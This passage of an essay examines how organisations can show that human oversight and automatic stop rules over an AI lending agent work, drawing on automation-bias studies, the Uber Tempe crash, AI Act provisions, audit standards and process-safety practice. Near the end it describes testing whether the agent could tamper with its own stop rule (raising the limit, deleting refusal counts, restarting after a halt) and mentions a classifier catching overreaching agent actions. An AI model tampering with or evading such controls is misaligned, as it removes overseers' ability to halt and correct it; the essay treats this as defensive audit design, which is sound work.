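| Choices between Germans and Italians | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Favoured Germans |

The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured. These professionals were still as likely to follow it as their colleagues were to follow the fair AI.

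The professionals did not follow either AI very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time. This weak influence was still enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. They rejected good advice partly to favour the applicants they preferred, but they were no more inclined to reject advice because it was discriminatory.

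In this study, a limit set in advance did more against gender bias than human review did. Removing gender from the model's inputs eliminated the difference between men and women in the final choices. Professionals' freedom to disagree with the generic AI did not prevent discrimination. Removing nationality had no such effect, because the professionals brought that bias themselves. German participants preferred German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians.

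An important limitation of the experiment as a test of oversight is that participants were paid for picking good performers, not for treating applicants fairly, so someone who followed the generic AI was doing what the researchers paid for. But many loan officers have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and continuous monitoring of the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

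Researchers at the University of Washington found a stronger effect. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the recommendations to base a choice on. This may explain part of the difference from the European result.

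### The test car in Tempe

Hiring and lending experiments mostly measure how people use advice, which is a different task from stopping a system that gives no warning. The best-known failure to stop such a system happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

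The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Volvo had equipped it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned both off while testing its own system and did not fully replace them. Uber's system could not brake hard to lessen an unavoidable crash, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to act.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 miles an hour. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator spent much of that time looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

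The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an attentive operator of Uber's automated test car would probably have had enough time to avoid the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, or reduce its force. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it usually works. Uber had not adequately recognised that risk or supervised its operators effectively. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator looking away, but recording her could not return her attention to the road.

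Omission errors like this one are hard to prevent by hiring better people. The operator had the authority to intervene, a working brake and steering wheel, and, according to the NTSB, enough experience and knowledge of the system. She had every ability that a law on human oversight might require, but she wasn't watching, and Uber had switched off the safeguards that didn't depend on her attention.

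The crash is much weaker evidence for relying on software alone. Uber's software had the woman in view for 5.6 seconds and misjudged her throughout, an error that an attentive driver could have corrected. Emergency braking could have acted while the driver was inattentive. Uber later kept the human driver and made Volvo's warning and braking available as a backup while its own system was driving. NTSB found that this backup reduced the risk.

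### Do agents make their overseers worse?

An overseer can correct inattention immediately, but needs much longer to recover a lost ability to recognise bad decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to intervene.

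Agents make review harder. The user has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's steps and foresee their consequences all at once. The record she would need to read is long, technical and growing while she reads it. She therefore takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

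Suppose the bank hires a loan officer after it starts using the agent. She and an older colleague can both click "approve", but she has never worked out from payslips what an applicant can afford, so she has no estimate of her own to compare with the agent's. Her colleague once had that skill but hasn't used it for two years.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent is working well and use them to train it further. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, and these make careful review even less likely. The bank could start this loop by sending its officers' approvals back to the software company as examples of good decisions.

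The argument about lost skill is plausible but less well established than automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment and describe the loop as a possibility. Some of the evidence they cite is also only loosely related to supervising an agent, such as an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity.

Some researchers doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a plan she has to keep in her head. To adapt, people also need to find out about their mistakes. A developer learns quickly when a program crashes, but a loan officer who wrongly refuses someone may never hear of it.

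The bank would still lose skill if it replaced the officer with Rule 1. Whoever maintains the rule has to know why payroll figures and stated incomes differ, and people at the bank learn that by reading files. If nobody reads the files, the credit manager will eventually know less about mismatches than she did when she wrote the rule.

### Awareness of bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision in EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias, and they found little in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one.

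They object mainly to the way the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias appears among the people the deployer chooses to oversee the system. Even if the software company put a warning on every screen, the bank could still give its officer 18 seconds for each file. The Act requires the bank to assign competent, trained people, but it gives deployers no matching duty on automation bias.

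The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that an officer relied too much on the agent, an inspector would need to know the right decision, which is often difficult or impossible to establish. If the bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

The Joint Research Centre's results add to these doubts. Participants received an explicit warning about the generic AI, which was more specific than a general reminder about automation bias, but the warning did not make them less likely to follow the AI's advice. Their main fault was algorithm aversion, which the Act does not mention. A provider could therefore make overseers aware of automation bias and leave them just as likely to reject good advice for bad reasons.

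Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for following it. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

### Can better working conditions fix review?

A supporter of human review can reply that the reviewers in these studies had badly designed jobs. People review poorly when they have too many files, too little information and no practice, so an organisation should change those conditions before it abandons human review.

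The most popular proposal is to reduce the number of decisions people have to make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and fewer required approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and to let an agent finish a sensible unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole.

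This would surely help an officer with 200 files an hour, but it may not be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, and fatigue can hardly explain this because they made only 12 choices each. If Bainbridge is right, relaxing approvals for reliable agents also makes oversight harder, because the overseer gets less practice just as errors become rarer and harder to spot.

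Giving reviewers better information has also had mixed results. The same professionals saw how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. In an older experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. It may be more useful to show reviewers what an action will do than to explain why the system chose it. Wu and colleagues greatly improved approval decisions by showing the reviewer what a command did in a trial run, though their reviewer was an AI model.

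Another way to improve the information reviewers get is to show them some of it later. If the loan officer writes down her own decision before she sees the agent's, the recommendation cannot anchor her judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but they also cite initial evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. A bank that tried it should expect slower work and complaints from its officers.

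Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI to stay in practice. The bank could have each officer decide some applications from scratch every week. But practice without feedback would probably achieve little. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

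Some evidence suggests that changed conditions can help. In the University of Washington's experiment, one intervention reduced bias by 13 percent, a useful improvement that still left most of the bias in place. The Parliament Magazine also lists successes, including drivers who took over from an autonomous car in danger and ChatGPT users who spotted factual errors. These people could probably check the system against something they saw or already knew. A loan officer who sees only the agent's summary cannot do that, even with a light workload.

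### A rule and a reviewer on the same cases

Poor results for human reviewers don't show that a fixed rule would do better. Most of this research compares people who have AI advice with people who don't, and few studies compare a fixed rule with a human reviewer on the same cases.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment allows a rough comparison between people and a fixed rule, because always choosing the applicant with the higher grade is in effect such a rule. That rule would have earned most participants more money than their own choices did. But with the generic AI, it would presumably also have discriminated against women more consistently than the professionals, who ignored much of the AI's advice. Whether the rule or the professionals performed better depends on if the bank measures repayments or unfair refusals.

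Anthropic's controlled study of August 2026 is closer to a direct test, and the classifier did much better than human reviewers in it. But Anthropic was testing its own product. It also used clearly dangerous commands, and the ranking could be different for ambiguous requests.

Controlled studies also tend to leave out what people might do best, which is finding new information. To compare reviewers fairly, researchers give them all the same information and a fixed set of choices. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw six characteristics of each of two applicants and had to pick one. They could not call an applicant and learn, for example, that she had started a new job three weeks ago.

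## What evidence would show that the rule works?

To find out whether the bank's Rule 2 works, an auditor needs evidence about this automatic stop at this bank, which published studies can't provide. The auditor has to check only the narrow claim that the agent halts when more than 60 of the last 200 applications end in refusal. Whether a person also oversees the agent needs other evidence. Financial auditors have long tested similarly narrow claims about the software that controls a company's accounts, and engineers have done the same for automatic shutdowns in chemical plants.

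### One test, carried forward

Auditors of American listed companies follow *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reports. One such control might be a program that blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches an order.

The auditor examines both the design of a control and its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when it runs as intended, and it operates effectively if it does run that way. Rule 1 could operate effectively and still be badly designed, because it rejects the applicant with the new job as the credit manager intended.

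The PCAOB ranks four ways to test whether a control is operating, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. An auditor also may not infer that a control works because she found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, if Rule 2 never halted the agent during a month, the agent may have behaved well or the rule may not have been working.

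When a clerk checks invoices by hand, the auditor has to look at many of them because the clerk's care may vary from day to day. A program with a fixed condition treats the same input the same way every time, so one test of each kind of input can be enough. The PCAOB doesn't promise that one test is always enough, but it notes that human failure generally doesn't cause breakdowns in fully automated controls. It expects such controls to carry less risk if the company also has sound general controls over its computer systems.

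Those general controls matter most in later years. The PCAOB allows a method called benchmarking, in which the auditor tests the automated control once and treats the result as a baseline. The next year, she may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test if she verifies that it hasn't changed since the baseline. The company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and she must keep testing them.

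An unchanged program can give different results if the data it relies on change. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. Somebody could raise Rule 2's limit from 60 to 90 without changing its code, so the bank has to control changes to the limit as strictly as changes to the code.

A baseline also expires, even if nobody changes the control. A control designed for files with only positive amounts stops working when negative amounts appear. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval for renewing the baseline. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) considers three years generally appropriate, and advises renewing it sooner after significant configuration changes. Three years seems long for a rule that monitors an AI agent, because each update to the agent may produce cases nobody considered when testing the rule.

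### Why a model's judgement needs more tests

Suppose the bank adds a rule that a second model reads each draft refusal and blocks any whose reasons don't fit the applicant's file. The auditor can't test this rule with one input of each kind, because nobody can list the kinds. If Rule 2 halts the agent at 61 refusals, the auditor can tell from its code that it also halts at 75. But the second model may catch a letter that states the wrong income and miss the same mistake in different words.

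Benchmarking doesn't suit this rule either. The PCAOB considers the method more suitable when the auditor can match a control more closely to a defined program and when that program is more stable. The second model's judgement depends on a huge number of numerical weights, which no auditor can read as a condition. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may also replace it without any entry appearing in the bank's change log. The PCAOB regards benchmarking as especially effective for bought software whose supplier doesn't let customers alter the code, but only because such software is unlikely to change. That reason doesn't apply to a hosted model, since the supplier is the party most likely to change it.

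The bank could insist on a frozen version of the model to prevent silent updates, but one successful test would still reveal little about how the model will handle the next letter. The PCAOB adopted its standard in 2007 with ordinary software in mind, so applying it here is an inference, but the general principle carries over easily: controls that involve more significant judgements are riskier, so the auditor needs more evidence that they work. She therefore has to treat the second model more like the clerk and estimate its error rate from a sample.

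### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the auditor gives the second model 300 faulty refusal letters and it blocks them all. It might still miss some letters in future. To find the highest miss rate that reasonably fits her result, she works out the rate $p$ at which $n$ tests in a row would succeed only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 300 tests, $p$ is about 1 percent. If the model missed one faulty letter in a hundred, only about one in twenty runs of 300 tests would have no misses. Statisticians call $p$ the 95 percent upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, she needs about 3,000 tests without a miss.

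A single miss in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. A small test is weak evidence even with no misses. If Anthropic's Claude Code classifier had caught all 52 real overreaching actions in its test, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been about 5.6 percent.

The tests must also include letters with the error in question. Three hundred good letters would show how often the model wrongly blocks a letter, but not how often it misses a faulty one. If one refusal in a hundred is faulty and the agent refuses 40 applicants an hour, the bank would need about 750 hours of work to collect 300 real faulty letters, so it will probably write most of the faulty test letters itself.

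This casts doubt on both assumptions behind the calculation. One is that the tests are independent. If an employee writes ten faulty letters and turns them into 300 by changing the names, the auditor effectively has closer to ten tests, and the bound for ten tests is about 26 percent.

The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. An employee who invents faulty letters will tend to invent obvious faults, and a model can catch all of those and still miss the subtle ones that the agent produces. In the tests of Claude Code, miss rates varied widely with the choice of cases. Running more unrepresentative tests would only make the bank more confident in an inaccurate miss rate. The bank would do better to start from real letters, alter facts in copies of the files, and draw a new sample whenever the agent or its customers change noticeably.

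For Rule 2, a few tests chosen around the limit would be more informative than a large random sample. Among 300 separate batches of 200 ordinary applications, probably none would have more than 60 refusals, so the rule could pass every test without ever having to halt the agent.

### How engineers give credit to a protection layer

Process plants use a method called layer of protection analysis, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers says became popular after a 2001 book on it. Engineers take a particular accident, estimate how often its cause will occur, and give each safeguard a credit, which is the factor by which it reduces the risk. If a valve fails once in ten years and a safeguard with a credit of 10 protects the tank from bursting, they expect a burst once in a hundred years.

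A safeguard counts as protection against an accident only if it is specific to that accident, independent of the accident's cause, dependable and auditable. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a software manual, describes a tank in which a controller keeps the liquid from falling so low that pressure escapes downstream. An alarm for low liquid counts because it measures that level, has its own connections and hardware, is available at least 90 percent of the time, and can be routinely inspected.

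Primatech, a process safety firm, warns that the same safeguard may qualify for credit in one scenario and not in another, and that mistakes about this are common. For example, Rule 2 might earn credit against a fault that makes the agent refuse far more people, but not against the shift towards refusing part-time workers that leaves the total number of refusals unchanged.

It is easy to overestimate how independent two safeguards are. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008) is India's edition of the guidelines to IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. It describes a system that reduces a risk about 3,300 times, and explains that two such systems do not reduce it 3,300 × 3,300 times, or roughly ten million. Both may rely on the same technology, specification or maintenance crew, and so fail together. At the bank, if Rule 2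 counts refusals from a log that the agent writes, one fault in the agent could cause the wrong refusals and hide them from the rule. Counting letters at the mail server would be safer.

#### Why an alarm with a person earns less

Engineers can claim much more risk reduction for an automatic safety function than for an alarm that a person must respond to. In the first edition of IEC 61511, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), a function at the lowest certified level reduces the risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100. The next level reduces it by a factor of up to 1,000. The factor claimed for a plant's ordinary control system, which usually also runs the alarms, had to be below 10 unless the system met the standard's full requirements. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, explains that the second edition allows exactly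 10, as many engineers already assumed.

Better alarm equipment helps only a little, because the operator still has to notice the alarm, understand it and act in time. Suppose the alarm works 99 times in 100 and the operator then responds correctly 9 times in 10. Together they fail about 11 times in 100, which earns a risk-reduction credit of roughly 9. A perfect alarm would raise the credit only to 10. Adding a second alarm doesn't usually help either. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* advises counting one alarm per event in most cases, because the same operator watches the same screen. The engineering firm Kenexis objects to applying the certified levels to alarms at all, and mocks the idea of an operator certified to the third level.

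A certified function earns the higher credit through its design, its independence and repeated testing, so the bank can't claim that credit for Rule 2 merely because no person is involved. If the bank wrote Rule 2 in an afternoon and never tested it, the rule belongs, by analogy, with the ordinary control system.

These credits also measure reliability only against accidents that the engineers have listed. An operator who shuts down a pump because it smells of burning may prevent an accident they did not list, which the credits would not count. The standard normally requires a manual shutdown that works without the automatic logic, even if the plant's automatic function is excellent.

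#### Tests and bypasses

A safety function can fail without anyone noticing, because a plant may run for years without needing it. Under the standard, plants therefore periodically proof-test the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or motor that acts. If engineers change the logic, they normally have to test the whole function again. They also analyse every difference between the function's expected and actual behaviour, including the causes of false shutdowns.

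Sometimes staff must bypass a safety function, for example to repair a sensor while the plant runs. Derbyshire reports that the second edition of IEC 61511 requires a maximum time for the bypass, along with other measures to keep the plant safe during it. Nobody can check whether staff kept to the limit unless someone records each bypass. Schneider Electric's *Demonstrating compliance to IEC61511 Edition 2 clause 16*, a paper promoting the company's own tracking software, lists actual against permitted bypass time among the things a plant needs to track.

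### An audit file for Rule 2

Engineers often don't think about auditability until someone has to do the audit, according to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*. The bank would save itself trouble by compiling the file while it builds the rule, and the file could be short. Derbyshire complains about specifications that make a technician read 25 pages of project history before finding what she needs for a test.

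| Item | What the bank records for Rule 2 | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Halt the agent when a fault sharply raises total refusals | A later claim that the rule also catches discrimination |
| Limit | Who chose 60 in 200, when, and from which data | A number that someone picked to avoid halts |
| Deployed version | The code and settings now running on every server | Good test results for a version that isn't in use |
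| Change history | Each change, its reason, its approver and the new tests | Someone quietly raising the limit |
| Protection from the agent | The agent's permissions, and failed attempts to get round them | An agent that can switch off its own stop by a route the bank tested |
| Tests | Cases just below and just above the limit | A rule that never halts the agent, or halts it for no reason |
| Missing data | What happened when testers cut off the refusal count | A dead counter that looks like an hour without refusals |
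| Bypasses | Who switched the rule off, why, for how long, and what replaced it | A sound rule that was off when the bank needed it |
| Real triggers | Every halt with its cause and outcome, and every known miss | A rule that works only in tests |

#### The purpose and the limit

In a plant, the guidelines place the limit outside the normal operating range but below the point of danger, with an allowance for measurement error and the system's response time. The bank can set its limit in a similar way. If the agent normally refuses 40 applicants in 200 and the cases are independent, chance alone would push Rule 2's running count above 60 about once in 400 hours of work, or five times a year if the agent works office hours. Chance would push the count above 50 roughly once every working day, so 60 is the more practical limit.

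Besides the calculation, the bank has to record how many refusals it considers harmful and why it accepts the harm a fault could do below the limit of 60 refusals an hour. If ten people would wrongly go without a loan at 50 refusals an hour, that limit may be too high, even if it is convenient.

The guidelines distinguish an auditor, who checks whether competent people followed the procedures at the required times, from an assessor, who judges whether the decisions were adequate for safety. The bank needs both checks, because an auditor could find the paperwork for a limit of 150 in perfect order even if the limit isn't sensible. One person may carry out both.

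#### The version in use

The bank can identify the deployed version by storing a digital fingerprint of the code, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single character. It has to compare the fingerprint on every server because an update can miss one, as happened when Knight Capital installed its new code correctly on only seven of eight servers. The bank has to compare the settings too. Raising the limit to 200 would disable Rule 2, because 200 applications can't produce more than 200 refusals, and nobody would have to record the change as a bypass.

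A list of the agent's permissions is some evidence that it can't tamper with the rule, but a tester should also log in with the agent's account and try to raise the limit, delete refusals from the count and restart the agent after a halt. If she fails, she has ruled out only the methods she tried. The bank should repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

#### Tests around the limit

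The obvious tests are 60 refusals in 200 applications, which should leave the agent running, and 61, which should halt it. Other tests should check for likely programming mistakes. Suppose the agent refuses 15 of the first 100 applications after nine o'clock and 35 of the next 100, then 35 of the first 100 after ten and 15 of the next 100. The middle 200 applications include 70 refusals, so Rule 2 should halt the agent. A program that wrongly restarts its count every hour would count only 50 refusals in each hour and do nothing. Another test could spread 70 refusals evenly over 300 applications, which should not cause a halt because no 200 in a row contain more than about 47.

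At least one test has to cover the whole chain and confirm that letters stop going out. A test of the calculation alone would not have revealed that Knight's position limit was unconnected. The bank should also count how many letters go out between the sixty-first refusal and the halt.

The standard requires plants to test how a safety function responds to invalid values, such as a reading outside the possible range. For Rule 2, the tester could cut off the refusal count, send each refusal twice, or restart the agent so that there are fewer than 200 applications to count. Before the test, the file should state the expected response to each fault, because otherwise the bank might describe whatever happened as intended.

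#### Bypasses and real halts

The bank might have a legitimate reason to switch Rule 2 off, such as an advertising campaign that it expects to attract many applicants who can't afford a loan. The file should then record who approved the change, when the rule will come back on, and what will replace it in the meantime, such as holding all refusal letters. If staff switch the rule off every Friday because it keeps halting the agent, the limit or the agent probably needs attention.

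For each real halt, the bank should record the count, the cause, the letters already sent and what staff changed before the restart. Engineers also compare how often a safety function had to act with how often they expected it to. If the bank expected five halts a year and had twenty, either the agent is less reliable than the bank assumed or the limit is too tight.

A list of halts contains only the times the rule acted, so the bank must add faults it found in other ways, such as through complaints. Even then, real events will be scarce. If Rule 2 has faced four genuine faults and halted the agent each time, the upper bound on its failure rate from those events alone is about 53 percent. Most of the evidence for a rule that seldom acts must come from deliberate tests.

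## What evidence would show that a person still oversees the system?

The bank needs evidence, separate from Rule 2's test results, that a person can notice problems the rule misses and act in time. If the loan officer left in March and nobody took over the manual stop, the rule would still halt the agent at the sixty-first refusal and pass every test in its audit file.

### What the action log leaves out

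The bank already has a log of what the agent did. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that such a log often can't settle the legal questions that matter. His criterion covers yes-or-no findings of fact about specific events, such as whether protected data left an organisation. Nobody can establish such a finding from a record unless the record contains two things:

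- **A typing**, which assigns the recorded events to the relevant legal category.
- **The relation** on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over an action when it happened, or where a piece of information came from.

One of Janssen's examples is the question "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person had the authority to intervene and a usable intervention window when the agent decided. A bare log shows what the agent did, when it did it and whether it had permission. For one refused loan, the bank would have to add several facts:

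| What the auditor needs | Entry for one refusal | Found in a bare log? |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The agent refused the application at 10:02 | Yes |
| Its legal category | Refusal of credit to a consumer | No |
| When it took effect | The letter went out at 11:02 | Only if the log also covers the mail server |
| Who had authority | The loan officer, on duty from 9:00 to 13:00, with permission to cancel letters | No |
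| When she could notice | The refusal appeared on her screen at 10:02 | No |
| How fast she can act | Within 40 minutes in 95 percent of drills | No |

Janssen doesn't require a particular format, so the bank could gather these facts by matching the log with the staff rota, the register of permissions and the mail server's records.

Making the log tamper-evident lets a reviewer confirm that nobody has changed the entries, but it doesn't add the missing facts. Janssen also argues that a log can meet the AI Act's separate duty to record events automatically (Article 12) and still be useless as evidence that anyone could oversee the system.

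Meeting the criterion doesn't prove oversight. A record can be complete but false, or it can accurately describe an officer who had an hour to act but didn't know what to look for. The criterion also doesn't cover fairness, which depends on many decisions taken together.

In a single-author technical report, Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a bare log, a log with the links between events, and a record with both the links and the legal categories. If the panel with the bare log does as well as the panel with the full record on questions that depend on a relation, he will accept that the criterion is false or trivial. He has no results yet because he has not recruited participants. The experiment is hardly needed to show that nobody can read from a record what it doesn't contain, but it could show how often experts fill the gaps from context.

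### Forty minutes and 133 decisions

Suppose 95 percent of the bank officers' responses take 40 minutes or less, and the agent decides a case every 18 seconds. If the agent issues each decision immediately, about 133 decisions go out before an officer who takes 40 minutes stops it.

The bank can change this number by delaying the release of each decision. If $T$ is the number of minutes from the start of a fault until the stop takes effect, and $D$ is the delay in minutes, the number of faulty decisions that go out is

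$$N = \frac{200}{60}\,(T - D)$$

or zero if the delay is at least as long as $T$. This assumes that every decision after the fault begins is suspect. The table compares a fault that alerts the officer immediately with one that she can recognise only from an hour of decisions.

| Delay before release | Decisions issued if the alert is immediate ($T = 40$) | Decisions issued if the pattern takes an hour to show ($T = 100$) |
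|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 333 |
| 30 minutes | 33 | 233 |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 133 |
| 120 minutes | 0 | 0 |

With an hour's delay, the officer can stop the first letter after an obvious fault, but 133 letters still go out if the fault shows only as a pattern. A two-hour delay would cover both cases, and most applicants would probably not mind waiting two hours for a loan decision.

The delay works only if the officer's stop cancels the letters waiting to go out as well as preventing new decisions. Someone must also be on duty during the delay.

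The bank should plan for slow responses as well as typical ones. In its checklist, the EDPS asks organisations to measure operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide seriously slow responses. If officers respond in 5 minutes on 90 occasions and in 40 minutes on the other 10, the average is 8.5 minutes. In that time, 28 undelayed decisions would go out, but 133 would go out during each of the 40-minute responses, which happen one time in ten.

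### Stop drills

The bank can run drills to measure how fast its officers respond. A tester raises an alert without warning and measures the time until letters stop going out. The drills should include lunch breaks, late shifts and weeks when the usual officer is on holiday. The tester should also check what the halt leaves unfinished, such as an approved loan that the agent has recorded but not paid.

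A few drills provide little evidence about the slowest responses. The bank needs 59 drills in a row under 40 minutes before it can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of responses are that fast, by the same calculation used for the second model's miss rate. With one drill a week, that takes more than a year. The bank could reach 59 sooner by combining several officers' results, but it could then fail to notice that one officer is slow.

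A drill that starts with an alert doesn't test whether the officer would have noticed the problem without one. Some problems, such as abusive letters, might not trigger an alert.

### Planted errors

The bank can test whether the officer notices problems by planting deliberately wrong cases. The EDPS recommends doing this regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as it doesn't harm their performance or any individual. Spain's AESIA would confine such errors to a test environment, which is safer, but the officer may then guess that she is being tested. If the bank puts them in her live queue, it must make sure no money goes out when she approves one.

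*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches imperfect evidence for signs of trouble. A bank can't judge a loan officer's monitoring only by how many planted errors she catches, because an officer who refuses every loan catches them all. The bank also has to count the sound loans she wrongly stops.

Suppose one officer catches 80 percent of the planted errors and wrongly stops 20 percent of the sound cases, while a colleague catches 95 percent and wrongly stops 50 percent. A standard measure of how well each distinguishes the two kinds of case is

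$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of errors caught, $F$ is the share of sound cases wrongly stopped, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The result is about 1.68 for the first officer and 1.64 for her colleague. They tell good files from bad ones about equally well, and the colleague is simply readier to refuse.

When an officer misses an error, the bank needs to know why. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the person detects it, and the person interprets it correctly. If the applicant's debts were missing from the file, more training won't help. If they were on the fourth screen and the officer never got that far, the bank should change the screen or her workload. If she saw them and thought they were normal, she needs training or a clearer standard.

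*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers' training include cases known to be wrong. The bank should test the officer on different cases, or it will measure only whether the officer remembers the training. The planted errors should also be as subtle as the agent's real ones, as with the faulty letters used to test a second model.

The ICO, the UK regulator, suggests a tougher exercise called "mystery shopping" in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. A tester gives the reviewer deliberately misleading information when she disagrees with the AI. The bank could use this to test whether she keeps to a sound judgement under pressure.

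### When the officer never overrides

Suppose the loan officer decided 300 held loans last week and agreed with the agent every time. The agent may have been right each time, or she may have agreed without reading the applications.

The count alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If the agent is wrong about one held loan in a hundred, an officer who catches every error has only about a 5 percent chance of going through 300 files without an override. If it is wrong about one in a thousand, her chance is 74 percent. The bank therefore needs an independent estimate of the agent's error rate. It could get one by having another officer decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the agent's recommendations.

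The share of planted errors an officer catches is more direct evidence of oversight than the frequency of overrides. An attentive officer with a very good agent rarely overrides it but catches most of the planted errors, which an absent officer would miss. The EDPS lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as separate indicators, which makes sense because neither is enough by itself.

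Regulators have long been suspicious of reviewers who always agree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says they had already advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. But a target for overrides would be a bad way to follow this advice, because an officer who has to reverse five recommendations a day will reverse five whether or not they are wrong.

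The ICO wants the organisation to log the reviewer's reasons when she overrides the agent, along with the considerations behind her final decision. It also wants a way to review or overturn past decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The bank should ask for her reasons in a sample of cases where she agrees with the agent too, since otherwise the only record of most of her decisions would be a click.

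The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how a hiring manager may consider the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. An auditor who read only the successful candidates' files would overestimate how much human review the process involves. The bank should therefore sample refusals as well as approvals.

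### The people behind the job titles

The AI Act requires the bank to assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority, so an auditor will expect to see their names. She should also find a deputy for each shift and proof that the officer's account can cancel a letter. When Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to a hiring system, they found two official overseers whose roles were unclear enough that each might leave the work to the other.

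A job description is weak evidence of authority. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, overriding the system should not hurt a person's career when performance is measured by throughput. If an officer's bonus depends on how many files she closes, an auditor should ask what happened to the last officer who stopped the agent. The ICO also expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior management.

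A course certificate is equally weak evidence of competence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that she can still tell whether she should. The bank has better evidence if the officer's results on planted errors do not get worse from year to year.

### Reviews that could have changed the rule

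The credit manager, who is responsible for Rule 1, needs different evidence because she doesn't decide individual cases. She reads refusals on Fridays, which is a form of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. They distinguish this from correcting single outputs in real time and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The main evidence of her systemic oversight is a series of dated reviews.

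A useful entry might record that on 6 March she read 50 of Rule 1's refusals, found six applicants who had recently changed jobs, and turned the block into a hold for anyone hired within the last three months. The next entry might record that she kept the new version because officers were clearing the held files within a day and had found no further honest applicants among the refusals. Keeping the rule is as good evidence of oversight as changing it, provided she gives a reason that depends on what she read.

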